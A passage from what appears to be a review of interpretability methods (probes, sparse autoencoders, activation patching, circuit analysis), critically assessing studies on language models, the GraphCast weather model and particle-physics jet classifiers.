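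Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied a narrower case: small groups of units in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One prompt was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but the model first has to identify the main character, Simba. Yavuz selected 12 units and replaced their activations with the activations the same units had on a question whose answer is Simba. The models then answered "Simba".

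Twelve units have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all, for this question and others like it. A few units were often enough to change the answer, and sometimes two groups with no units in common could each do it. Such separate groups existed in 13 of the 15 cases in which the model only slightly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 in which it was more confident. This pattern needs a new test, because Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two kinds of case after seeing some of the data, and the confident cases involved different questions. The pattern may also arise simply because many small disturbances can change an answer that the model only slightly prefers, whether or not it has several mechanisms for finding that answer.

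### Stricter tests, simpler explanations or several accounts

One response to non-identifiability, suggested by Méloux and colleagues, is to require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify causally every component it leaves out. Yavuz's other experiment shows how an extra test can help. Setting 12 selected units to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. But replacing the selected units' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, so there was no evidence that these units held information about the particular city.

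Additional evidence has also helped resolve a real dispute. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that gave incompatible explanations of the same model, which had learned to combine mathematical operations such as reorderings of a list. McCracken and colleagues think the second team's results refute the first team's claim to have found a universal algorithm. Stricter tests can eliminate competing explanations, but nobody has shown that they would always leave only one.

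Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation that passes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that simplicity can mean the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and that these measures can rank explanations differently. Even a clear ranking may be weak evidence of how the network works. The first XOR recipe above uses four logical operations, one fewer than the second, but training rewards only the output, so this difference gives little reason to believe that the network follows the first recipe. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments.

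Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that connect many observations and are hard to adjust when a prediction fails. These qualities seem better guides than brevity, because an explanation that makes more predictions has more chances to be wrong. The pizza procedure, for instance, predicts both which pairs of numbers will get weak scores and how the scores will change as each input changes.

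The remaining option is to accept several explanations. This is fine when they describe different levels, as the pizza procedure and the approximate remainder theorem do. Physicists likewise use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions in different terms. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations that share a level and a purpose. If two of them correctly predict the effect of changing a unit, an engineer who wants to control the output can use either. However, these tests don't favour a researcher's claim that the network first computes x OR y over the competing explanations.

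## What can be read from a network's internal activations?

To explain how a network computes its output, researchers look in its activations for intermediate quantities, such as the x−y in the squares procedure for multiplying. One approach is to choose a property and test whether a small model can predict it from the activations. Another is to split the activations into thousands of simpler patterns and then work out what each one stands for.

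### Linear probes

Researchers call this small model a probe. The most common kind is the linear probe, which Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used on the orbit networks. It computes a weighted sum of one layer's activations:

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, ŷ is the prediction, and training sets the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a location has a cyclone, the probe passes the sum through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

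1. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know the property, and record the activations.
2. They adjust the probe's weights to reduce its errors, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
3. They score the probe on new inputs, using a measure such as accuracy, AUC or R².

If the probe scores well, the property is decodable from that layer. A low score is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes scored 62% to 75% at telling white pieces from black ones, but 99% at telling "my" pieces from "your" pieces. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so it can also miss information stored in a more complicated form. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a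 circle, and no weighted sum of a circle's two coordinates gives the day's number from 1 to 7.

### Control tasks

Probes can also score well for the wrong reason. Suppose a probe is trained to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. If "walk" is usually a verb in the training data, the probe can learn to recognise "walk" and label it a verb, even if the activations contain no information about grammar.

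*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check for memorisation. Each distinct word gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and a second probe of the same design is trained on these labels. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising words. The difference between the two probes' accuracies is called selectivity. If a probe scores 97% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity is 7 points, and memorisation could explain most of its success. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

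A probe's control has to match the shortcut the probe might be using. A cyclone probe could detect the location and predict from how often cyclones occur there. Shuffling the labels among different days at the same location would test for this, because it preserves each location's cyclone rate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes that predict whether a language model will succeed. The model's position in the text could be enough to predict success, so the control shuffles the labels among cases at the same position. All 50 of the main probes had a higher AUC than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

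*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving each word a fixed label, since in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes received activations from a random model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. This makes selectivity harder to interpret, though it is still useful for ruling out a specific shortcut.

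### Decodable information that does not affect the output

Even a perfectly selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the property being probed. For example, a small network with inputs x and z could compute two activations, x+z and z, and output the first minus the second. The output is always x, so z doesn't affect it, even though a probe can read z from the activations.

| Experiment | Activations | Output |
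|---|---|---|
| x = 2, z = 3 | 5, 3 | 2 |
| Change the input z to 10 | 12, 10 | 2 |
| Set the second activation to 0 | 5, 0 | 5 |

A probe can read z perfectly from the second activation, but changing z at the input never changes the output. Someone who ran only the probe might conclude that the output depends on z. The ablation in the last row seems to support the same wrong conclusion, because removing the second activation changes the output from 2 to 5.

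The ablation is misleading because the network would compute the same activations, 5 and 0, for x = 5 and z = 0, so the experiment in effect changed x as well. To change only z, one would have to change both activations by the same amount, along the direction (1, 1). The probe's weights give a different direction, (0, 1), because the probe can ignore the first activation.

Amnesic probing, a more refined method described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), has the same problem. It removes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. In this example, that again means replacing (5, 3) with (5, 0). The removal is also incomplete, because the first activation still contains z. If x and z vary independently and by equal amounts, a new probe could recover half of the variation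 in z from x+z alone. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns of this in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

The network uses the second activation to cancel the z in the first. So z has a role in the procedure even though the output doesn't depend on it. A mechanistic explanation would include the cancellation, while a functional explanation would correctly leave z out.

### Image transformers that count

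Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar mismatch in a 12-layer image transformer that they fine-tuned to count black squares and rectangles on a plain background. The model reached 100% accuracy. It divides an image into patches and updates a vector for each patch at every layer, along with a summary vector that it uses to produce its answer.

Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from these vectors. They also used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the network with the activation from another run. For example, one image contained objects A and B, and a second image contained only A. Copying the vector for A from the first run into the second at the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2, so the vector must have contained some information about the rest of the image.

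| Vectors | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object patches | Middle | Only weakly | Yes |
| Object patches | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary | Middle | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary | Final | Yes | Yes |

Huang and Chang suggest that attention heads in the middle layers are still moving information from the object patches into the summary vector, so information added later could outweigh a change made to the vector at that stage. They call this interpretation preliminary.

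The weak probe results in the middle layers are the least reliable part of the study. The probes were trained on only 750 images, and each vector contains 768 numbers, so more data or a nonlinear probe might have given better results. The final-layer result is more reliable, and it must hold at the end of the network, because information in the object patches can't reach the summary vector after the last attention heads have run, even if a probe can easily read that information.

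### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to search for patterns in the activations. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need labels or a property chosen in advance. Researchers designed it for superposition, in which a layer stores more learned features than it has units.

The autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. In the version that researchers have applied to the weather model GraphCast, the equations are:

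a = TopK(W_enc(v − b))

v̂ = W_dec a + b

The vector v contains the original activations, W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, and b is a learned constant vector. The first equation computes a score for every dictionary entry, keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second multiplies each entry's direction, a column of W_dec, by its score and adds the results to get v̂, an approximation of v. Training reduces the squared difference between v and v̂. Other versions keep every positive score but train with a penalty proportional to the sum of the scores, which pushes most of them to zero.

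In the earlier superposition example, the simple readings were correct when one feature occurred alone but were halved when A and B occurred together. A dictionary with the right directions that used those readings as its scores would therefore reconstruct A and B together at half the right size. A trained encoder can learn better scores, but in practice some error remains.

Researchers usually call the dictionary entries features, though an entry may not stand for anything recognisable. To check whether it does, they look at the inputs that activate it or compare it with labelled data.

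### Features that a probe reads and features that a model uses

A dictionary also lets researchers break a probe into parts. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) does this for a probe that separates true from false statements in the language model Gemma 2 9B. The probe's AUC was 0.98 with the model instructed to answer deceptively.

The probe's output is approximately a sum over dictionary entries. Each entry contributes its activation multiplied by how closely its direction aligns with the probe's direction. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the entries once by alignment alone and once by how steeply the model's preference for "True" over "False" changed with each entry's activation. Only 22 entries were in the top 200 of both rankings.

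They then removed groups of entries and counted how often the model's answer switched. Removing 16 entries from the top of both rankings switched 13% of answers, and removing 54 switched 27%. Removing equal numbers of entries that ranked highly only for the probe switched 6%, and removing random entries switched 1%. The probe-only entries affected the probe's output more than the shared ones did, so the probe depended on them more than the model did.

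The paper's title overstates this result. Removing the probe's entire direction switched 18% of answers, so the decoded information did affect the model's behaviour. Alignment alone failed to identify the important entries. An entry can align closely with the probe but be almost inactive, so removing it does little. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 entries using both alignment and activation, removing them switched about 18% of answers. The gap between shared and probe-only entries also narrowed, to 12% against 8.5%, when they ranked the entries on half the data and tested them on the other half. The study covers one layer of one model.

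### Cyclones in GraphCast

GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. It represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, with 512 activations at each point, and updates these activations in 16 layers. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on layer 8, using four decades of weather data. The dictionary they studied most closely has 4,096 entries, of which at most 32 are active at any point.

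Many entries followed daily or yearly cycles. Two of them tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not one of GraphCast's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other variables, but say they have shown only a correlation. Sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons, as do many other things near the poles, so an entry could match its extent without representing ice. A better test would be to check whether the entry also follows the ice in years when its extent is unusually large or small.

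As a control, the researchers trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. This autoencoder's entries also had daily and yearly cycles, so such cycles can come from the weather data without GraphCast having learned anything. The researchers also compared the 20 most active entries from each version by eye. Those from the trained model looked much more like weather patterns, while those from the random one mostly marked fixed regions of the globe. Some entries from the trained model also followed the layout of its mesh, which is not a feature of the weather.

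To find an entry for tropical cyclones, they trained a separate probe on each dictionary entry and compared its predictions with labelled maps from 2019 to 2021. Cyclones cover only about one mesh point in 10,000, so a probe that always answered "no cyclone" would be 99.99% accurate. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore used the F1 score, which combines two measures:

- Precision is the share of the flagged points that really are in a cyclone.
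- Recall is the share of the cyclone points that the probe flags.

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1. Suppose cyclones cover 100 points, and a probe flags 150 points, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/150 = 0.4, its recall is 60/100 = 0.6, and its F1 is 0.48.

The best dictionary entry, number 3243, also had an F1 of 0.48, while the best single unit in the layer had an F1 of 0.01. The unit's score is better than chance, although MacMillan and Ouellette describe it as essentially random. Flagging every point on the globe would give an F1 of about 0.0002, and even a unit that responded to 90% of cyclone points and 1% of the others would score about 0.02, because false alarms would far outnumber cyclones. The dictionary entry is a much better detector, but the units may well contain useful information in combination. The dictionary's advantage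 varies with the phenomenon. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, a single unit scored 0.30 and did better than one of the autoencoders. For atmospheric blocking, in which a pressure pattern stays in place for days, no entry scored above 0.1.

An entry that detects cyclones might have no effect on the forecast, so MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied its activation by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step of ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida (2021). They left the rest of the layer's activations unchanged, including the part the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct.

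Higher factors produced stronger winds and lower pressure, and lower factors weakened the storm. With a factor of 1.5, the storm grew unphysically out of control. With the other factors, it kept roughly the same path and died out over land. For moderate changes, the winds stayed in balance with the pressure differences around the storm's centre, as in a real hurricane.

This is good evidence that the entry's direction influences storm strength in GraphCast. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast has a physically accurate concept of a cyclone because, as MacMillan and Ouellette point out, the later layers may have corrected an unrealistic change.

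### Repeating the cyclone study

If a dictionary entry is one of GraphCast's own parts, another autoencoder trained on the same layer should learn it too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each learned an entry that matched cyclone positions, with a typical F1 between 0.345 and 0.512. The best entry led the second best by 0.308 in one dictionary but by only 0.027 in another, so calling the best entry there "the cyclone feature" would be arbitrary.

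All five dictionaries did contain several entries that carried information about cyclones, and a smaller group that matched both a storm's position and the shape of its pressure field. When the researchers repeated the analysis in all 16 layers, the best entries in the early layers matched a cyclone's current position more closely than its position six hours later. From layer 8 onwards, the best entries matched the later position more closely. This suggests that the layers gradually turn a description of the present weather into a forecast, although it doesn't show how. Liu and colleagues did not alter any entries, and they write that their results "establish correspondence rather than use".

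### A dictionary with learned curves

In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) argues that ordinary sparse autoencoders are too rigid for weather, where an effect may appear only above some threshold. They apply the same function to every entry's score, setting negative values to zero. Cheon's alternative, KAN-SAE, uses learned curves like those in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, with a separate curve for each entry. Cheon compared the two methods on one layer of SONNY, a small weather transformer.

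| Measure | KAN-SAE | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Live entries, out of 1,024 | 975 | 566 |
| Variation in the activations explained | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Distance from the centre of the 2019 European heatwave | 2° | 51° |
| Distance from the centre of Typhoon Mangkhut | 3° | 3° |

The heatwave result is the most interesting because the ordinary dictionary's closest match was over the Middle East. Cheon added the KAN-SAE entry's direction to the activations during forecasts of the heatwave, which raised the predicted temperature by up to 1.4 °C on average across Europe and by more than 3 °C in parts of France and Spain.

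The counts of live entries aren't quite comparable, so the difference between them is less impressive than it looks. An entry in the ordinary autoencoder counts as live if it is ever active, while one in KAN-SAE counts if its curve is large enough. Cheon concludes that nonlinear curves are essential for interpreting weather models, yet the ordinary autoencoder located the typhoon equally well. KAN-SAE changes how the entries are scored, but it still reconstructs the activations as a weighted sum of directions, so it doesn't go beyond linear superposition.

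Cheon also describes a "push–pull" circuit behind the heatwave entry, made up of two first-layer entries whose correlations with it are 0.90 and −0.90. These correlations could arise simply because all three entries follow the seasons. Showing that the first-layer entries drive the heatwave entry would require altering them and checking whether it changes.

### Criticisms of sparse autoencoders

Liu and colleagues' unstable entries are typical. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of an autoencoder's entries stay the same when researchers retrain it from a different random start, although common and clear entries tend to be more stable.

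Several dictionaries can describe the same activations. If a layer represents storms by the direction (1, 0) and ocean by (0, 1), a storm at sea gives the activations (1, 1). A dictionary can describe these with its storm and ocean entries, or with a single "storm at sea" entry. Both descriptions are exact, but training favours the single entry because it keeps fewer entries active. The storm entry would then be inactive for storms at sea, and anyone who used it to detect storms would miss them. In language models, an entry for words that start with S may likewise be inactive for "short" if "short" has its own entry.

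Autoencoders also fail to reconstruct part of the activations. In the truth-probe study, the reconstruction error was about 21% on a normalised scale, and the two weather dictionaries that Cheon compared missed 13% to 16% of the variation. The missing part may contain something the network needs. Adding it back during an experiment, as MacMillan and Ouellette did, keeps the network working normally but doesn't explain it.

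A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the entries are right either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the TopK type, which the GraphCast studies used, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common, so autoencoders may miss how a weather model represents rare events.

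In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models but kept each direction close to its random starting value. These autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones on three standard tests.

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Can a language model describe what activates an entry? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Can a single entry identify a known concept? | 0.69 | 0.72 |
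| Can changing entries edit one fact and leave others alone? | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Training could still change the entries a great deal under this rule. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. A direction that meets this requirement can also have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to its starting value. When the directions could not move at all, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Even so, fully frozen directions could match the trained ones at identifying concepts, because among tens of thousands of entries, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

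Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which raises a similar concern. If a dictionary from an untrained network also contains recognisable entries, those entries may reflect patterns in the data, like the daily and yearly cycles in the random copy of GraphCast.

Defenders can reply that many of these results count against the tests more than against the autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising evaluation methods, not the whole approach. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared a trained autoencoder with a random one, and the random one did clearly worse on all six tests. But three of the tests did not detect when the researchers shuffled the directions among the dictionary entries, so those three give no evidence that an entry's direction is correct.

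In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still treated sparse autoencoders as a standard tool, but advised researchers to regard a dictionary as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features". They recommended probes and other supervised methods when the concept is known, and experiments to check what each entry does. This seems right for scientific models. A dictionary is most useful for suggesting properties that nobody thought to probe for, and an entry's instability matters less if researchers then test the property itself.

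### From features to a procedure

Unlike input scores, dictionary entries give researchers candidates for a network's intermediate quantities. In GraphCast, researchers found a direction that tracks cyclones and affects their predicted strength. A full explanation would also include which earlier quantities the model combines to compute the value along this direction, how it combines them, and how later layers turn the result into winds and pressures.

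A list of the quantities in a layer doesn't determine what the network does with them. The small network with activations x+z and z subtracts the second from the first. Another network could compute the same two activations and add them, giving 8 instead of 2 when x is 2 and z is 3. Any probe or dictionary trained on that layer would be the same for both networks.

The operations between GraphCast's layers are especially hard to see from the dictionaries, because researchers train a separate dictionary for each layer and nothing links the entries in one to those in the next. The model also passes information along the connections between mesh points, but MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoders covered only the points. The two researchers describe the cyclone entry as a building block for future circuit analyses.

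## How does circuit analysis trace a computation?

Researchers use circuit analysis to work out how a network computes one layer's quantities from the previous layer's. They change parts of a running network and follow the effects to find the circuit that produces a particular behaviour.

### Choosing a behaviour and a corrupted input

A circuit explains one behaviour on one set of inputs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied the two-names task in the language model GPT-2 small. For example, if the text is "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to", the right next word is "Mary".

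Researchers next choose a measure of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Mary" to that of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to probability because the components' contributions to it mostly add together. With only two possible answers, a component that adds 2 to the logit difference can raise the probability of "Mary" from 50% to 88% or from 99% to 99.9%, depending on what the other components contribute.

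The comparison also needs a corrupted input, which resembles the original "clean" input but lacks the information that researchers want to trace. Changing "The Colosseum is in" to "The Louvre is in" can reveal components that handle the landmark, but not a component that only registers that the answer should be a place, because that component responds the same way to both inputs.

### Ablation and activation patching

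The simplest experiment is ablation, which replaces a component's output with another value. Researchers often use zero, but a component may rarely output zero, and later layers may depend on its average output. Wang and colleagues therefore used the component's average output over sentences with three different names, which kept the grammar and removed the repeated name.

Activation patching takes three runs. Researchers run the network on the clean input and save its activations, then run it on the corrupted input. They run the corrupted input again with one saved activation copied in, and calculate how much of the lost score returns:

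recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 on the clean input, −2 on the corrupted input and 1 after patching, the recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5. A recovery of 0 means patching had no effect, and 1 means it restored the logit difference to its clean value. Values below 0 or above 1 are also possible.

Researchers can also copy a corrupted activation into the clean run, and the two directions can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B are both on for the clean input and off for the corrupted one, and the output depends on them as follows.

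| The output needs | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Output stays off | Output switches off |
| Either A or B | Output switches on | Output stays on |

The first direction tests whether A's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the second tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Someone who tried only one direction could miss A.

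The results also depend on how the input is corrupted. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two methods, swapping a word for a similar one and adding random noise to the word's vector. On the two-names task, the two methods identified different attention heads. On factual questions, adding noise produced a clear peak of importance in one group of layers, while swapping words produced a much weaker one. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal computation by creating inputs unlike any it has learned to process.

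### Tracing paths

Patching a component shows its total effect, including effects that pass through later components. Path patching measures the effect along each route separately. Suppose A equals the input, B doubles A, and the output is A + B. The clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0, so the outputs are 3 and 0. Patching the clean value of A into the corrupted run gives 3, which recovers the full effect. If only B receives the clean value, the output is 2, so the route through B accounts for two-thirds of the effect and the direct route from A to the output accounts for one-third.

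Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output in this way and found a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others stop the final heads from attending to "John", and the final heads copy the remaining name. To test the copying separately, the researchers fed names through the final heads. The name they fed in was among the head's five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

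This last test matters because finding the important parts doesn't explain what they do. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) states that localisation "does not consider what computations they perform".

### Testing a whole circuit

A circuit is sufficient if it still produces the behaviour after researchers ablate everything outside it. It is necessary if the behaviour disappears when they ablate the circuit and keep the rest. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary if other components can produce the same behaviour.

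Neither test shows that every component of the circuit is needed. To check this, Hadad and colleagues go through the components repeatedly, removing any that the circuit can do without, until they can remove no more.

Researchers should also compare the circuit with random ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 language-model circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. It can be harder to show that a circuit is necessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a 2024 paper that examined six existing circuits, found that removing the circuit did not always do more damage than removing a random one of the same size.

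### Six heads for recognising top quarks

Rai and Ganguly applied these methods to their jet classifier, a small Particle Transformer with about 1.3 million parameters that separates top-quark jets from those of lighter quarks and gluons. Its input is a list of up to 200 particles per jet, plus four quantities for each pair of particles, including the angle between them and their combined mass. The network processes the particles in four layers, each with four attention heads. Two more layers combine the results into a single vector, which the network uses to classify the jet.

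Rai and Ganguly set each of the 16 heads to zero in turn and measured how far the average logit difference fell for top jets. They kept the six heads whose removal reduced it most. This is a reasonable way to choose candidates, but it ignores the other jets. A head that raised the score of every jet equally would look important even though it didn't help separate top jets from the others.

They then patched the six heads, assigned each a role, and tested whether the heads were sufficient by adding them one at a time with the remaining heads set to zero. L0H1 means head 1 in layer 0, with numbering starting at zero.

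| Head added | Assigned role | Recovery from patching | AUC with the heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | Primary source | 4.25 | 0.868 |
| L3H3 | Readout | 0.71 | 0.892 |
| L1H0 | Relay | −1.13 | 0.905 |
| L0H2 | Secondary source | −1.92 | 0.909 |
| L1H3 | Relay | −2.48 | 0.947 |
| L1H1 | Relay | −2.95 | 0.953 |

In this account, the source heads in the first layer gather information, the relays use it to pick out pairs of particles typical of a heavy particle's decay, and the readout head combines the results.

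The full network's AUC is 0.979, so the circuit keeps 97.3% of it. That percentage overstates how much of the network's performance the circuit keeps, because guessing already scores 0.5. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, another 2024 paper, measures performance relative to a baseline without specific input information. With guessing as the baseline, the six heads keep (0.953 − 0.5)/(0.979 − 0.5), or about 94%, of the network's advantage. They rank the wrong jet higher in 4.7% of pairs, compared with 2.1% for the full network.

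Even guessing may be too low a baseline, because the test switches off only attention heads and leaves the ordinary layers and the final two layers working. A probe trained on the particles' vectors before any head has run reaches an AUC of 0.918. The network might not be able to use that information without its heads, but its AUC with all 16 switched off would be a useful comparison.

The circuit does worse on jets of similar mass. When Rai and Ganguly divided the jets into three groups by mass, the circuit kept only 80% to 83% of the full network's advantage over guessing within each group. This may be because the six heads are good at using mass, which helps less when masses are similar, and the other ten heads make finer distinctions.

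Among 200 random sets of six heads, eight did at least as well as the chosen circuit, which puts it at the 96th percentile. If that rate holds for all 8,008 possible sets, about 320 would do at least as well. The contrast with Bayat Makou and colleagues is partly due to the network's size, since six heads are more than a third of the 16 available. Still, the test gives little reason to single out these six. Rai and Ganguly acknowledge that they did not test minimality, and by their own figures the circuit scores 0.947 without L1H1.

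### A negative denominator

The patching results are harder to interpret than they look in the table. Rai and Ganguly made the corrupted jets by replacing particles with those of another jet in the same batch. Half of the jets in the dataset are top jets, so the replacements often came from a jet of the same class. The average logit difference was 0.021 for the clean jets and 0.089 for the corrupted ones. The denominator of the recovery formula is therefore 0.021 − 0.089 = −0.068.

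A negative denominator reverses the usual meaning of the scores. L0H1 has a recovery of 4.25, so patching it changed the average by 4.25 × (−0.068), or about −0.29, and made the jets look less like top jets. Patching L1H1, which has a recovery of −2.95, made them look more like top jets.

The small denominator also makes modest changes look large. After the first of the two final layers, top jets have an average logit difference of about 3.7 and other jets about −2.5, a gap of 6.2. A change of 0.29 is about 5% of that gap, so it doesn't support Rai and Ganguly's conclusion that L0H1 alone recovers most of the discriminating signal. Replacing each top jet with a jet from the other class would have given a large, positive denominator and a clearer test.

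When Rai and Ganguly swapped whole jets instead, all six scores kept their signs but shrank in size. They attribute the shrinking to an even smaller denominator, which can't be right, because dividing by a smaller number makes a score larger. Random noise made the network confident that every jet came from a lighter quark or a gluon. They reject noise partly because it makes the denominator positive, although that is the normal case for the formula. Their better reason is that the noisy jets were too unlike the training data.

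### Sources, relays and redundancy

The evidence for the route from source to relay to readout is also incomplete. Rai and Ganguly measured each connection by patching an earlier head and recording how much a later head's output changed. Patching L0H1 changed the readout head's output by 1.35, while patching the relays changed it by only 0.68 to 0.75. L0H1 could be acting through the relays or bypassing them. Path patching proper would distinguish these possibilities by holding the relays fixed while patching L0H1.

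The researchers also removed heads in pairs. Removing two heads from the same layer did much less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, which they interpret as redundancy. But if two heads can replace each other, removing both should do more damage than that sum.

There is probably a simpler explanation. The program may have removed only one head from each pair within a layer, in which case the results are not evidence for or against redundancy. Removing L0H1 and L0H2 together lowered the logit difference by 0.732, and the study's other figures imply that removing L0H2 alone lowers it by the same amount. For all four pairs within a layer, removing both heads did the same damage, to within rounding, as removing one of them alone.

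### Two prongs or three

The three quarks from a top quark's decay often leave three concentrations of energy in the jet, called prongs. Two of them come from the W boson. Rai and Ganguly used linear probes to test how well the network represents standard measures of this structure. These measures compare sums over pairs, triples or larger groups of particles, weighted by their momenta and the angles between them.

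| Measure | Prongs | R² before any head | Highest R² in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₂ | 2 | 0.670 | 0.945 |
| D₂ | 2 | 0.639 | 0.845 |
| N₃ | 3 | 0.374 | 0.804 |
| C₃ | 3 | 0.303 | 0.672 |

The two-prong measures are easier to decode, and D₂ kept its advantage over a three-prong measure after the researchers removed the influence of jet mass. They conclude that the network has largely reduced the task to finding the W boson. This fits the attention patterns of several circuit heads, which give more weight to pairs of particles with a large combined mass.

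But the gap exists before any head runs, and predictions of the three-prong measures then improve more. The two-prong measures may be easier to predict with a weighted sum. Four of the six heads also distinguish top jets from others more strongly by attending to pairs that belong to three-prong patterns. Rai and Ganguly suggest that the heads use three-prong information to choose particles but mostly pass on two-prong information. That is possible, but a probe can't show which information the network uses.

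Erasing a quantity from the activations is a more direct test of whether a network uses it. Neeraj and Sarkar (2026, *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*) did this in a larger Particle Transformer that sorts jets into ten classes with 74.6% accuracy. Erasing a two-prong measure lowered accuracy by 17.0 percentage points and erasing a three-prong measure lowered it by 12.3, compared with 5.4 for random erasures of the same size. So that network relies on both kinds of information, or on something closely related to them. The loss may be larger for the two-prong measure because several of the ten classes are two-prong decays.

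In the small network, a linear probe can already read the class from the activations after the first layer, before any relay has run, with an AUC of 0.971. The AUC rises only to 0.977 by the fourth layer. This also complicates the account of the relays, because they add little that a linear probe can detect. They may still convert the class information into a form that later layers can use.

Applying the network's own final classifier to the fourth layer gives an AUC of 0.111. Reversing the ranking would give 0.889, so the fourth layer still contains the information. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the next layer mainly rotates this information into the directions that the final classifier uses.

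### One extra photon

A more precise corruption gave clearer results in another jet model, OmniLearned. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026) added a single photon carrying 0.1% of a jet's momentum. The share of W-boson jets that the model accepted fell from 80% to 54%, although such a faint particle should hardly matter.

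One head gave the photon 57% of its attention on average, and no other head in the model's main body gave it more than 5%. Restoring that head's output from the clean run removed 58% of the change in the score. Restoring two other heads, one at a time, removed 19% and 17%.

The researchers traced the problem to the training data. OmniLearned had learned to identify which dataset a jet came from, and two of its datasets had different minimum energies for neutral particles. The model therefore treated a very faint photon as evidence for the second dataset. Adding a photon with energy below the first dataset's minimum cut the model's probability for the correct dataset from 99% to 1.5%. An earlier model trained on only the first dataset didn't have this weakness.

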